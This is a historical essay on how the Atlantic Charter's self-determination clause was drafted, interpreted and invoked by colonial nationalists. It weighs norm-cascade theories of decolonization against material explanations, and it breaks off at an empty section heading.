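# Self-determination from the Atlantic Charter to UN Resolution 1514, and the norm-cascade explanation of decolonization

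## Colonial empires in 1941 and the theory of norm cascades

Self-determination is the claim that a people may choose its own political status. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill put a version of it into the Atlantic Charter, their joint statement of war aims, in August 1941, when hundreds of millions of people lived under foreign rule. On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly proclaimed it a right of all peoples in Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples (the 1960 Declaration). By 1975 the European overseas empires had ended, apart from a few remnants. Who counted as a people, and whether the choice had to include independence, remained in dispute throughout.

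Historians call the end of these empires decolonization, and they disagree about why it happened so fast. One answer from political science is that a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, spread among states until holding colonies was no longer respectable. The best-known version is the norm cascade, in which the remaining states adopt a new standard quickly once enough others have accepted it, largely out of imitation and concern for their legitimacy. Competing answers involve money, armies and the Cold War. To judge between them, we need to know what the empires looked like when the Atlantic Charter came out and exactly what the theory claims.

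### Who ruled what

*Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) estimates that about 644 million people, more than a quarter of the world's population, lived in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies in 1938. Britain ruled the largest share by far: India (which then included Pakistan and Bangladesh), Burma, Ceylon, Malaya, large parts of Africa, islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and the European populations of Malta and Cyprus. France held Indochina, much of North, West and Central Africa, Madagascar, and islands in the Caribbean and Polynesia. The Netherlands had the East Indies, today's Indonesia. Belgium had the Congo, Portugal had Angola and Mozambique, and Spain kept the remnants of a once vast empire. Outside Western Europe, Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan, and the United States ruled the Philippines, to which Congress had already promised independence.

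By the summer of 1941, Germany occupied the Netherlands, Belgium and much of France, so those countries' overseas possessions had lost normal contact with their capitals. British forces had taken most of Italy's East African territory. Japanese troops were in Indochina, though French officials still administered it.

Dependencies came in several legal forms. A colony in the strict sense belonged to the ruling state. In a protectorate, such as French-ruled Morocco or Tunisia, a local ruler kept his title and some authority at home, while the protecting power took over foreign affairs, defence and often much else. Mandates were created after the First World War, when the victors divided up Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. They held these territories on behalf of the League of Nations and reported once a year to a League commission in Geneva, which could question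 them but could not inspect a territory or overrule its government. Palestine, Tanganyika and South West Africa (now Namibia) were all mandates in 1941. The idea behind the mandates, that a colonial power governed as a trustee and had to answer to others for its conduct, outlived the League.

None of these labels determined how much say the inhabitants had. A territory is self-governing if it runs its own internal affairs, and independent if no outside authority stands above it. Britain had long granted the first without the second. The dominions of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa governed themselves for years under loose supervision by the Crown, and became fully sovereign only with the Statute of Westminster in 1931. South Africa's black majority had no part in this. In India, elected ministers ran the provinces from 1937, yet in 1939 the viceroy declared the country at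 war with Germany without consulting the ministers.

In *Quasi-States* (1991), the political scientist Robert Jackson argues that a country is either sovereign or not, and that statuses such as trusteeship are separate legal categories rather than degrees of sovereignty. A colonial power could therefore sincerely promise more and more self-government without ever promising independence. Much of the argument between 1941 and 1960 was about the difference between the two.

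### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Most of this argument took place in the UN General Assembly, which did not exist in 1941. The UN Charter of 1945 gave every member state one vote in the Assembly, whatever its size or wealth, and gave the Assembly wide freedom to discuss and recommend. On important questions, a resolution needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Some Assembly decisions take direct effect inside the organization, such as setting the budget, creating committees, and admitting new members that the Security Council has recommended.

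Outside that internal business, an Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states. The Assembly could not order Britain out of Kenya. It had no troops or compulsory sanctions to enforce such an order, since binding enforcement belongs to the Security Council, where Britain and France each held a veto. A declaration also does not bind states as a treaty does. *Human rights and the social construction of sovereignty* (Reus-Smit, 2001) notes this difference for human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 set a common standard, but its obligations gained formal legal status only through two covenants, which states signed in 1966 and which came into force ten years later.

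Resolutions can still have softer effects. A vote records how many governments hold a view. A resolution gives petitioners and diplomats words to quote back at a colonial power, and it can set up a committee that keeps asking questions. Lawyers may also cite it as evidence of what states believe the law to be. If resolutions helped to end empires, they did so through argument and reputation, which norm theory studies.

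### The speed that needs explaining

The table below counts states by the date they joined the UN. The totals of 51, 82 and 144 come from Jansen and Osterhammel, and the others come from UN membership records. The count of former dependencies is approximate because a few cases, such as Israel and the Gulf emirates, could be classified either way. India, the Philippines, Syria and Lebanon were founding members before they were fully independent, so they do not appear as newcomers.

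| Period | UN members at the end of the period | New members that had recently been dependencies | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 (founding) | 51 | – | – |
| 1946–1959 | 82 | about 15 | 1.1 |
| 1960 | 99 | 17 | 17 |
| 1961–1970 | 127 | about 27 | 2.7 |
| 1971–1975 | 144 | about 12 | 2.4 |
| 1976–1980 | 154 | about 10 | 2.0 |

Almost nobody in the colonial ministries expected this. According to Jansen and Osterhammel, political elites in London and Paris believed after the war that they could manage the handover to local leaders they trusted over several decades. A number of colonial experts accepted after 1945 that colonial rule in Asia would end, but nearly all of them thought it would last in Africa.

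Reus-Smit's later essay *Protean Power and Revolutions in Rights* gives the rate as 1.26 new states a year between 1946 and 1960, and 3.86 a year in the decade after the 1960 Declaration. He links the tripling to a collapse in the legitimacy of empire. But at 1.26 a year, fifteen years yield about nineteen states, which leaves almost no room for the new states of 1960. Seventeen former dependencies joined the UN that year, all by early October, two months before the vote on the Declaration. (Jansen and Osterhammel count eighteen new memberships. Eighteen territories did become independent, but Mauritania did not get its seat until 1961.) If those seventeen are counted in the earlier period, the table gives about 2.1 new members a year up to the end of 1960 and 2.7 in the ten years after, a much smaller increase.

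This rules out the simplest version of the normative explanation, in which the General Assembly voted and the empires then dissolved. The broader explanation could still be right, since a standard can spread well before anyone writes it into a resolution. It has to account for why so many colonies across several empires became independent around 1960, whether they had strong nationalist movements or hardly any.

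### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the American political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), sets out the model that later writers most often apply. The model generalizes from existing studies, and the paper illustrates it mainly with votes for women and the laws of war. The paper defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A sense of "ought" distinguishes norms from other rules. Breaking a norm draws disapproval, while keeping it draws praise or, where the norm is old and secure, no reaction.

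Nobody can observe a norm directly, but governments that fall short of one tend to explain themselves, and their explanations leave a record. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States, which felt obliged to justify its continued use of land mines in Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had no need to do so. Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This is essential for decolonization, because the argument would be circular if the colonial powers' departure were the only evidence for the norm that is supposed to explain it.

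The life cycle has three stages, with a threshold between the first two. In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. These are people or groups with strong views about how their community ought to behave. The standard example is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. Much of the persuasion is framing, which means naming and describing a practice in a way that makes it look wrong. Norm entrepreneurs always have to contend with existing practices and beliefs. Dunant had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and the opponents of empire faced a settled belief that "advanced" peoples had a duty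 to govern "backward" ones.

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organizational platform from which to promote their norms. Some create one for the purpose, such as the Red Cross. Others work inside an existing organization that has other business, and its structure then affects which norms emerge. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the UN and decolonization as an example. One vote per state is useful to governments with little else to bargain with. In most cases, they argue, a norm must also be adopted into specific international rules or organizations before it can spread widely, because this clarifies what counts as a violation and who coordinates the disapproval. They allow exceptions, such as women's suffrage, which spread before any global institution had adopted it.

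The tipping point comes next, and Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about where it lies. The first is that tipping rarely occurs before a third of the states in the system have adopted the norm. The second is that it depends on which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm's goal can't be achieved without them. Britain and France were critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. By May 1997 about sixty states, roughly a third of the total, supported the ban, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 in the treaty by that December. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out, so the critical states did not have to be unanimous.

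The critical states for decolonization are the colonial powers, so the comparison with land mines is imperfect. A mine ban would still remove most mines if one producer stayed out, but Angola and Mozambique would remain colonies if Portugal did not accept the norm against colonial rule.

After the threshold the norm cascades, and the mechanism changes from persuasion to socialization. International organizations, networks of campaigners and states that have already adopted the norm press the rest to conform through diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by material rewards and penalties. Governments that give way want legitimacy abroad, partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries think of it. They also want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. The model's most distinctive prediction is that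 at this stage a government may adopt the norm even if no domestic movement is asking for it.

The last stage is internalization, when people stop arguing about the norm and follow it largely out of habit. Professional training and bureaucratic routine contribute much to this, because officials learn the norm as part of the job. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2019) uses the prohibition of torture as a test case to argue that even internalized norms stay open to challenge and that compliance is far from automatic. She proposes adding a fourth stage to the model, regression, for norms that become obsolete, change or give way to others.

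### Votes for women as the model case

The pattern is clearest in the suffrage figures, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners first met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, about ten times the earlier rate. Until 1930, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterward countries did so without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later, so great powers were not imposing their habits on others.

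The twenty states that had adopted women's suffrage by 1930 were about a third of the total, so there were around sixty states. By 1950 sixty-eight had adopted it. At least a few of the late adopters must therefore have been new states, which presumably gave women the vote because it was a standard feature of a modern country. This bears on decolonization because it shows that a norm cascade can come partly from new states adopting the norm, without existing states changing their position.

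With decolonization this effect is far larger, because the norm itself produces new states. Accepting women's suffrage in Sweden or Brazil did not change the number of governments, but Ghana's independence in 1957 gave the Assembly another vote against colonialism. Former dependencies rose from somewhat over a fifth of UN membership at the end of 1959 to a little over a third at the end of 1960 simply because more of them joined. Whether the norm tipped in 1960 depends on which states one counts as supporters. Latin American, Arab and Soviet-bloc governments had condemned colonialism for years, and counting them moves the one-third mark much earlier, perhaps to around the founding of the UN, when no cascade followed.

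Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge this weakness. They write that scholars had good quantitative evidence that norms tip, but no theory of why and no way to predict when or where. A threshold that can be located only afterwards is more a description than a cause. Their model still yields some usable expectations. They suggest, for instance, that wars discredit the losing side's ideas, and that claims about equality before the law and bodily harm to vulnerable groups gain support easily across cultures. After the defeat of Nazi Germany, both expectations favoured a campaign against government by racial hierarchy.

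### Jackson, Crawford and Reus-Smit

Three writers have given normative explanations of decolonization in particular. All three argue that changes in ideas about legitimate rule contributed to it, but they disagree about which idea changed first.

Jackson argues that the rule for admitting new states changed. The introduction to *Quasi-States* contrasts "positive sovereignty", the older standard that developed in Europe alongside the modern state, with the "negative sovereignty" that upholds statehood in much of the Third World. Under the older standard, a country had to satisfy the European powers that it could govern itself effectively and provide for its citizens. From the late 1950s, this requirement no longer applied. Colonies now had a right to independence whatever their capacity, and a right to freedom from outside interference afterwards. Jackson calls the resulting countries quasi-states,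 and an earlier article, *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, describes them as independent "largely by international courtesy".

This account explains the speed of decolonization rather well. A colonial power that had to prepare each territory for statehood could take fifty years, and could always find that the territory was not quite ready. Once readiness ceased to matter, that reason for delay was gone. In Jackson's sequence, human rights came after decolonization. Many of the new states treated their people badly, and in his view the international human rights regime grew up in reaction, to limit the sovereignty that decolonization had granted.

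Reus-Smit accepts Jackson's thesis about the speed of the change but disputes the order of events. He first objects that Jackson describes a revolution in the rules without explaining why self-determination gained such force when it did. He then raises three facts that are difficult for Jackson's account. Governments negotiated the main human rights texts before or during the great wave of independence, not after it. Newly independent states such as India and Pakistan took a leading part in the drafting, and at times gave civil and political rights priority over economic ones. These states also relied heavily on human rights when they argued for self-determination.

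The mechanism in his own account is grafting, which means justifying a contested claim by tying it to a value the audience already accepts. The peace settlement of 1919 had left self-determination as a right of ethnically defined nations in Europe. Nazism had disgraced that version, which was also of little use to colonies with mixed populations, so supporters of self-determination at the UN based it on human rights instead. In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia proposed that the Human Rights Commission study the right of peoples to self-determination. A year later a group of mostly Asian and Arab states asked the Assembly to write that right into the draft covenants, arguing that no basic human right was secure without it. By December 1952 the Assembly had called self-determination "a prerequisite to the full enjoyment of all fundamental human rights". An empire that claimed to respect human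 rights now had to explain why it denied the precondition for them. *UN Resolution 1514*, an article on the making of the Declaration, traces a similar development from the Universal Declaration through the 1955 conference of Asian and African governments at Bandung.

In a later essay, Reus-Smit adds a reason why linking self-determination to human rights succeeded. He argues that when people hold rights simply as moral beings, there is always a question of who qualifies, and anyone excluded has a strong incentive to challenge the exclusion. He also points out that Western governments, including the United States, Canada and Australia, tried to limit how far human rights norms would apply in colonies and federal states, but post-colonial states defeated the attempt.

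Reus-Smit is closer to right than Jackson about the dates, though not by as much as he suggests. The Universal Declaration of 1948 does precede most independences. But the covenants, which gave it legal force, came in 1966, when the main wave was over, and he concedes that abuses in the new states fed the growth of the human rights regime from the 1970s on. He and Jackson seem to be talking in part about two periods of the same regime. Saudi Arabia, one of the states that grafted self-determination onto human rights, had abstained on the Universal Declaration only two years before it argued for the link. This fits Reus-Smit's account, which calls the link an "immensely rational strategy", and Finnemore and Sikkink likewise expect norm entrepreneurs to be calculating. But it also means that speeches and drafts at the UN can only establish which argument the opponents of empire chose, not whether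 anyone in the British or French cabinet found it persuasive.

In *Argument and Change in World Politics*, Neta Crawford (2002) treats ethical argument as a cause of change over five centuries of colonial history. The chapter *Self-determination* counts seventy territories decolonized between 1945 and 1979, and treats that wave as the implementation and extension of beliefs that people had already worked out. Between 1750 and the 1930s, reformers attacked slavery and forced labour, the practices that made colonialism profitable. As those practices lost their legitimacy, colonialism itself became harder to defend. In this account, the reformers' attacks came before both human rights in the UN sense and the new rule of sovereignty, and the colonialism that ended in the mid-twentieth century was already different from, and weaker than, that of the eighteenth.

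Crawford's long view is useful because it shows that the story of decolonization began before the Atlantic Charter. A cause at work since 1750 can explain why empires were vulnerable, but it has trouble explaining why so many colonies became independent in 1960 and so few in 1935. Explaining the timing also requires a faster-acting cause, such as a tipping point, a change in the admission rule, or a shift in material power.

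### The rival explanations

Three rival explanations don't rely on norms. The first is that the war had ruined the imperial powers, which faced debts and voters who wanted welfare spending, and could no longer afford colonies. The second is that nationalist movements, some of them armed, made colonies harder to hold until staying was no longer worth it. The third is superpower rivalry, in which Washington and Moscow both professed to oppose colonialism and competed for the loyalty of the colonized. Reus-Smit answers each, drawing on historians of the empires. John Darwin doubts that the economic case had turned decisively against empire in the 1940s and 1950s, and thinks the war may even have revived British interest in some colonies. Nationalist movements were strong in some places and weak in others. The United States toned down its anti-colonialism as the Cold War deepened. R. F. Holland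 grants that Western Europe's power fell after 1945, but finds it very doubtful that it fell in relation to Upper Volta. These answers work well against each explanation alone, but less well against a combination. A French government that had lost one war in Indochina and was fighting another in Algeria might let its quiet colonies go to avoid a third, without any change in moral outlook. Crawford, in the chapter *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation*, acknowledges that explanations from economics and the balance of power are powerful competitors to her own.

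### Four tests

Most of the evidence on decolonization fits more than one of these explanations, because the UN votes, the colonial wars, the budget crises and the Cold War all fell in the same twenty years. Four questions are better than most for distinguishing between the explanations.

The simplest test is timing. If the spread of a norm caused the withdrawals, acceptance of the norm should come before the decisions to withdraw, and withdrawals should speed up after the supposed tipping point even where local pressure had not changed. The relevant date is that of the decision, which may precede the independence ceremony by years. The seventeen states that joined the UN in 1960 are a problem for dating the tipping point to Resolution 1514, because governments had settled their independence before the Assembly adopted it. A tipping point somewhere in the 1950s would avoid this problem but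 would need separate evidence, which statistical work on the dates of independence can help to look for.

Officials' motives also matter. Public statements are weak evidence of them, because a government leaving a colony for lack of money has every reason to say that it is leaving on principle. Private papers are better evidence. They can show whether ministers and civil servants, writing for each other, worried about votes and criticism in New York, and whether those worries changed a decision or only the way they presented it. Officials need not have sincerely accepted the norm, since embarrassment and a wish for good standing are exactly the motives Finnemore and Sikkink expect in a cascade. Cases with mixed motives are the hardest to judge. If criticism abroad made it politically impossible to shoot demonstrators, then a norm was making the colony harder to hold by force, and the two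 explanations are compatible.

Some territories had no revolt, cost little to keep and attracted no superpower interest. Material explanations offer no strong reason for a colonial power to leave such places, so withdrawal from them is better evidence for a norm than withdrawal from Algeria. The evidence is still imperfect, because a colonial power may have left a small colony after a larger neighboring colony became independent, ending the naval route or regional administration that had made the small one worth keeping.

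Finally, some governments refused to give up their territories. Portugal held on in Africa until the mid-1970s, and South Africa kept South West Africa even longer. The theory allows for holdouts, so refusal alone does not refute it. If the norm had force, these governments should have felt obliged to argue in its terms, for example by denying that their territories were colonies, and their refusal should have isolated them or lost them support. If they ignored the criticism with few consequences and gave way only after military defeat, a coup or a collapse in revenue, the material explanations are stronger, at least for these cases.

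## The Atlantic Charter and how colonized peoples read it

The Atlantic Charter is the earliest text that normative explanations of decolonization rely on, and colonies had almost no part in making it. Roosevelt and Churchill met on warships off Newfoundland between 9 and 12 August 1941, while the United States was still neutral. Churchill wanted American arms and, if possible, American entry into the war, while Roosevelt wanted a public statement of principles for the peace. As the FDR Library's *Atlantic Conference* points out, their statement was not an official document.

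### Four days of drafting

Roosevelt's worries were about Europe. On 14 July he had cabled Churchill about rumours that Britain was making secret promises to occupied countries, such as giving Trieste to Yugoslavia. In the telegram, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *The Atlantic Charter (1941)*, he recalled the trouble that promises to Italy had caused in 1919. He suggested a public statement that Britain had made no commitments about territory, and thought plebiscites might settle the future of some small states.

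*A Synchrony of the Atlantic Conference* (Dropkin 1997) prints the successive drafts of the Charter and explains that Roosevelt let the British write first because an American draft might have attacked colonialism and trade preferences so openly that the conference broke down. Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote the first draft, Churchill revised it, and Sumner Welles, the American under secretary of state, then redrafted it twice. The third clause of the British draft already included the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. Nobody altered that part, but the rest of the clause changed with each draft.

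| Draft | What followed the right to choose |
|---|---|
| British draft, 10 August | A concern to defend freedom of speech and thought, without which the choice would be "illusory" |
| Welles's first redraft, 10 August | Nothing |
| Roosevelt's revision, 11 August | A wish to see self-government restored where someone had "forcibly removed" it |
| Agreed text, 12 August | A wish to see "sovereign rights and self-government" restored to those "forcibly deprived of them" |

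Welles cut the British ending because a promise to "defend" anything sounded like an American guarantee, which the United States could have honoured only by going to war. The historian Mark Reeves, in *‘Free and Equal Partners in Your Commonwealth’*, credits Churchill with the words about restoring self-government. The drafts that Churchill (1941) circulated to the War Cabinet on 20 August are evidence against this, because the idea first appears in the version Roosevelt handed him. Churchill apparently contributed the phrase "sovereign rights", since Dropkin mentions that he accepted the third point with a minor change, and those words are the only substantive addition.

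Churchill told the Cabinet that the chief difficulties in the negotiations had been the fourth clause, on trade, and the seventh, on disarmament. The Americans wanted access to markets "without discrimination", which threatened the Ottawa agreements, the system of tariff preferences within the empire. Churchill held out until they accepted a reservation for "existing obligations". He was reading the text as the head of an imperial government, yet he asked for no such protection in the third clause, which suggests he didn't expect anyone to apply it to the colonies.

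Roosevelt remarked that morning that nothing could be more futile than rebuilding the League of Nations Assembly. *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles, 11 Aug 1941* (Welles, 1941) records Welles's later reply that if Britain and the United States were going to police the world, the smaller powers would need an assembly where they could complain and join in recommendations. He called it "the most effective safety valve that could be devised". Roosevelt agreed, and said he had meant only that such a body could not exercise the League's old powers during a transition period. Neither man mentioned colonies in this exchange.

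### The third clause, word by word

The text that Roosevelt released on 14 August had no title. London's *Daily Herald* called it the Atlantic Charter that same day, according to Dropkin. Churchill told Parliament that he and Roosevelt had signed it, but Roosevelt told reporters in December 1944 that no signed charter had ever existed.

In the third clause, the two governments say that "all peoples" have a right to choose "the form of government under which they will live". They "respect" this right, but they don't grant it or promise to enforce it. The clause doesn't define a people or make any exceptions. It also doesn't mention independence, so on a narrow reading a people might choose between a monarchy and a republic, or between one kind of colonial council and another. On a wide reading, a people may also choose to end foreign rule, because that is itself a form of government.

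The second half of the clause uses the weaker verb "wish". Sovereign rights and self-government can be "restored" only to people who once had them, which fits Norway or Poland in 1941. But the clause doesn't specify when those rights were lost or who took them, and the Charter doesn't mention the Nazis until its sixth point. Burma was a kingdom until British troops deposed its king in 1885, so it fits the wording about as well as Norway does. Nigeria, which Britain put together in 1914, doesn't fit as a country, though several of the older states within it do.

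Any people, whatever its history, can therefore invoke the first half, while the second half is a remedy for conquest. Much of the later argument was about whether the second half limited the first.

### Attlee, Churchill and Roosevelt disagree

Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, had read the Charter over the BBC in Churchill's absence. The next day, 15 August, he visited the London hostel of the West African Students' Union and told the students he believed its principles would apply "to all the peoples of the world". The remark travelled. A body of European businessmen in Burma later blamed it for the hopes of the Burmese prime minister. (Ibhawoh, in *Testing the Atlantic Charter*, implies that the students extracted the statement only after a West African delegation visited London in 1943, but Reeves takes it from *The Times* of 16 August 1941.)

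Churchill gave his own reading to the Commons on 9 September. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he said it was wise for neither party to an agreed statement to put special interpretations on it without consulting the other, so he would say only what the declaration did not do. He said it did not qualify Britain's earlier statements about India, Burma and the rest of the empire. At the meeting, the two leaders had "in mind, primarily," the nations of Europe under Nazi rule. He called that "quite a separate problem" from the gradual growth of self-government among peoples who owed allegiance to the Crown. British policy towards those peoples, he said, was already "entirely in harmony" with the ideals behind the Charter.

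Churchill did not reject the principle in the speech, but claimed that Britain was already meeting it by its own methods and at its own pace. Historians often report the speech as a flat denial that the Charter applied outside Europe, and Reeves's quotation from it omits the word "primarily". For a Burmese or a Nigerian, the practical result was the same as a flat denial. Later in the speech, Churchill promised to return Syria to the Syrians, who would assume "their independent sovereign rights" as early as possible. Syria was a French mandate, and he evidently found it easier to apply the language of the third clause to another country's dependency.

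The drafting record mostly supports Churchill's account of what the two leaders meant. It doesn't settle how others were entitled to read a text about "all peoples", and members of Parliament said so. Two days later, the Labour MP Reginald Sorensen reported "very great dismay" and asked why the principle should apply to other countries but not to Britain's own (Hansard, 1941). Leo Amery, the secretary of state for India and Burma, referred him to Churchill's speech. On 22 October Sorensen asked whether the words about existing obligations, which Churchill had inserted to save the tariff preferences, could be used to hold back self-government. The junior colonial minister replied that he could "only agree with the statement as I read it" (Hansard, 1941). In November 1942 the colonial secretary, Oliver Stanley, was still repeating the formula "entirely in harmony" (Hansard, 1942).

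In November 1941, after the British asked him to echo Churchill's reading of the Charter, Roosevelt gave a visitor from Burma much the same answer that London had. But in a radio address on 23 February 1942, he said that the Charter applied "to the whole world". Reeves describes this as a response to anticolonial agitation in the United States, and adds that Roosevelt never pressed for the promise to be kept. By late 1944, Roosevelt was treating the Charter as an objective that might take centuries to reach.

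### U Saw's mission for Burma

That visitor was U Saw, a nationalist politician who had been prime minister of Burma under a British governor since September 1940. He first proposed a trip to London on 29 July 1941, two weeks before the Charter appeared. He wanted a guarantee that Burma would become a self-governing dominion, like Canada or Australia, after the war. A year earlier Britain had offered only its "best endeavours" towards that status and a discussion after the war. Saw told the governor that he needed a firmer promise before he could bring Burma fully into the war effort, and that nothing less would satisfy nationalists at home.

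The Charter gave Saw a better argument for the same request. On 16 August he handed the governor a statement praising it as "a charter of liberties for all peoples" and concluding that it must lead Burma to national freedom. Churchill's speech in September damaged that hope, and a mass meeting in Rangoon kept a minute's silence in disappointment. Saw went anyway. He told an American reporter that he would have nothing to negotiate if Churchill lived up to his own words.

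Churchill received U Saw on 18 October and refused any new declaration. He said that liberal ideas would prevail once Britain had won, but that the Charter was a "unilateral declaration" that the British government was free to interpret. Less than six weeks earlier, he had told the Commons that neither party should interpret it alone. Saw received only one written assurance, a letter from Amery that repeated the promise of 1940 and that Amery described to the Cabinet as "quite non-committal".

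Saw, who had kept quiet in the press until then, now said that Britain should free the countries in its own empire before it freed the countries under Hitler. He also printed a pamphlet for journalists and members of Parliament that used the restoration half of the clause with some skill. Britain had taken Burma by force in the 1880s, so the Charter, applied without reservation, entitled the Burmese to their independent kingdom. By asking only for self-government within the Commonwealth, he could present his demand as a concession. The pamphlet got no press coverage. On 26 November he cabled Roosevelt from the United States to ask for a second joint statement saying that the Charter applied to all peoples "without exception", but the State Department advised against replying.

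The attack on Pearl Harbor forced Saw to travel home by way of Lisbon, where he visited the Japanese consul. American naval intelligence reported that he was planning a government under Japanese protection. He denied it, but the British arrested him and held him in Uganda for most of the war. By the time they brought him back in 1946, a younger man, Aung San, led the nationalist movement, and Aung San's followers regarded what Saw had asked for in 1941 as the bare minimum. Burma became independent in January 1948, outside the Commonwealth.

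Reeves suggests that a promise in 1941 about Burma's post-war constitution might have kept the country in the Commonwealth, and perhaps even made it harder for Japan to conquer. The first effect seems possible, but the second is hard to believe, since Japan overran Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in the same months and a promise would not have supplied the troops and aircraft that Burma lacked.

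### Azikiwe's memorandum for West Africa

Nnamdi Azikiwe had studied in the United States and edited the *West African Pilot*, a popular Lagos newspaper. In November 1941 he cabled Churchill to ask whether the Charter applied to British West Africa. Nobody answered, and he put the telegram on his front page. He got a chance to ask in person in the summer of 1943, when the British Council, which promoted British culture abroad, invited eight West African editors to see wartime Britain. Officials hoped the tour would educate potential troublemakers. Azikiwe brought a memorandum, "The Atlantic Charter and British West Africa", compiled largely from his own editorials.

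The memorandum explicitly based its claims on the third clause. It called for an end to the crown colony system, in which London appointed the government, and for the immediate appointment of Africans to official posts. It also proposed representative government, a separation of powers, rights for citizens, and social, educational and economic reforms. Under its timetable, the four territories (Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Sierra Leone and the Gambia) would have internal self-government within ten years and complete self-government within fifteen. Ibhawoh reads this as sovereign independence by 1958. Six of the eight editors signed, one of them with nineteen reservations. The Gambian editor and the Hausa editor from northern Nigeria refused.

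Stanley had told Parliament that July that Britain would guide the colonies towards self-government, but he gave no date, so Azikiwe was mainly asking him to add a timetable. The Colonial Office didn't reply. In an internal note, one official called the memorandum "clap-trap" and doubted that many West Africans could understand it. Another conceded that it probably represented what educated Africans wanted. The memorandum's forecast proved more accurate than the Colonial Office's. The Gold Coast became independent as Ghana in 1957, Nigeria in 1960, Sierra Leone in 1961 and the Gambia in 1965.

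The West African Students' Union in London was bolder than Azikiwe. In April 1942 it had asked for control of internal affairs at once, and for full self-government no more than five years after the war ended. Azikiwe dismissed the resolution at the time as vague and naive. When he moved closer to it in 1943, his newspaper presented the agreement as a coincidence. Reeves connects this with a split in Nigerian politics two years earlier, which had left Azikiwe needing to outdo other organizations that claimed to speak for the country.

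### "Africans' Claims" in South Africa

South Africa presented a different problem, because it was already sovereign and a white minority governed it. A committee under the scholar Z. K. Matthews went through the Charter point by point and wrote a bill of rights to follow it. The African National Congress (ANC), the main political organization of black South Africans, adopted the resulting document, *Africans' Claims in South Africa*, in December 1943. On the third point, the committee argued that peoples in some parts of Africa could have sovereign rights and governments of their own choosing, but that where a European minority had entrenched itself in power, as in South Africa, Africans should have full citizenship and a direct share in governing the existing state.

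The bill of rights therefore did not demand a separate country. The ANC wanted the vote for all adults regardless of race, equality before the law, the repeal of the pass laws that controlled where Africans could travel and live, a fair redistribution of land, equal pay and free schooling. Its president, Alfred Xuma, sent the document to the prime minister, Jan Smuts, and asked for a meeting. Smuts refused, replying through his secretary that he did not accept Xuma's attempt to stretch the Charter to cover African conditions. Within two years Smuts was helping to write human rights into the preamble to the UN Charter.

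Saw asked for a dominion, Azikiwe for independence by stages and the ANC for equal citizenship, and the clause was broad enough for each to quote it in support. Only the ANC's demand could be met without the ruling power leaving, and it took the longest to achieve.

### Were these demands for human rights?

Ibhawoh, a historian of human rights in Africa, wrote his article against scholars who keep anticolonialism out of human rights history. In his account of their arguments, the historian Jan Eckel points out that the Charter did not mention human rights and that many of its colonial admirers didn't use the term. Eckel argues that they seized on the Charter because it promised self-determination, which nobody had yet formulated as a human right and which the Universal Declaration of 1948 did not explicitly include. Brian Simpson, a legal historian, makes the more basic objection that human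 rights activism is about limiting what a state may do to an individual, whereas opponents of empire wanted to free a whole people and give it a state of its own. Simpson thinks the two movements shared a belief in human dignity.

The best support for Simpson comes from events after independence, which Ibhawoh describes frankly. Kwame Nkrumah urged Ghanaians to seek "the political kingdom" first, and his government later suppressed individual liberties in the name of the nation. As independence approached, Azikiwe himself opposed reforms that would have strengthened Nigeria's regions against the centre, and he was ambivalent about self-rule for minorities. This is roughly what one would expect if the aim all along was a sovereign state.

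Ibhawoh replies that the sharp distinction between the rights of peoples and the rights of individuals suited the colonial powers, which wanted to sponsor human rights at the UN without applying them to their colonies. Historians who adopt that distinction as a definition assume their conclusion. He also points out that colonial governments not only denied people a vote but also imposed forced labour, jailed people arbitrarily and restricted speech and movement, so resistance to them was partly a defence of individuals. After the war, petitioners from Cameroon sent the UN lists naming people whom officials had deported, arrested or killed. He answers the charge that nationalists used the language of rights only as a tactic by saying that Western and communist governments did the same.

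The documents of 1943 support Ibhawoh's position better than these general arguments do. In his *Political Blueprint of Nigeria*, published that year, Azikiwe listed rights to health, education, religious freedom, public assembly and collective bargaining. The ANC's bill of rights was largely about how a state should treat individuals. Both texts predate the Universal Declaration by five years, and also predate the campaign to tie self-determination to human rights, which Reus-Smit dates from 1950. But Azikiwe's model for a bill of rights was Virginia's of 1776, which weakens the case for the Charter's influence. Saw's case for Burma fits Simpson's description much better than these two texts do, because it was about the status of a country.

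The answer therefore varies by document, and for "anticolonialism" as a whole it depends on the definition. Simpson's definition is clear, but it would exclude much of what the ANC and Azikiwe were asking for. For explaining decolonization, it is more useful to know that colonial politicians had joined the two ideas well before diplomats did at the UN, and that doing so gained them nothing from the British or South African governments during the war.

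### Movements older than the Charter

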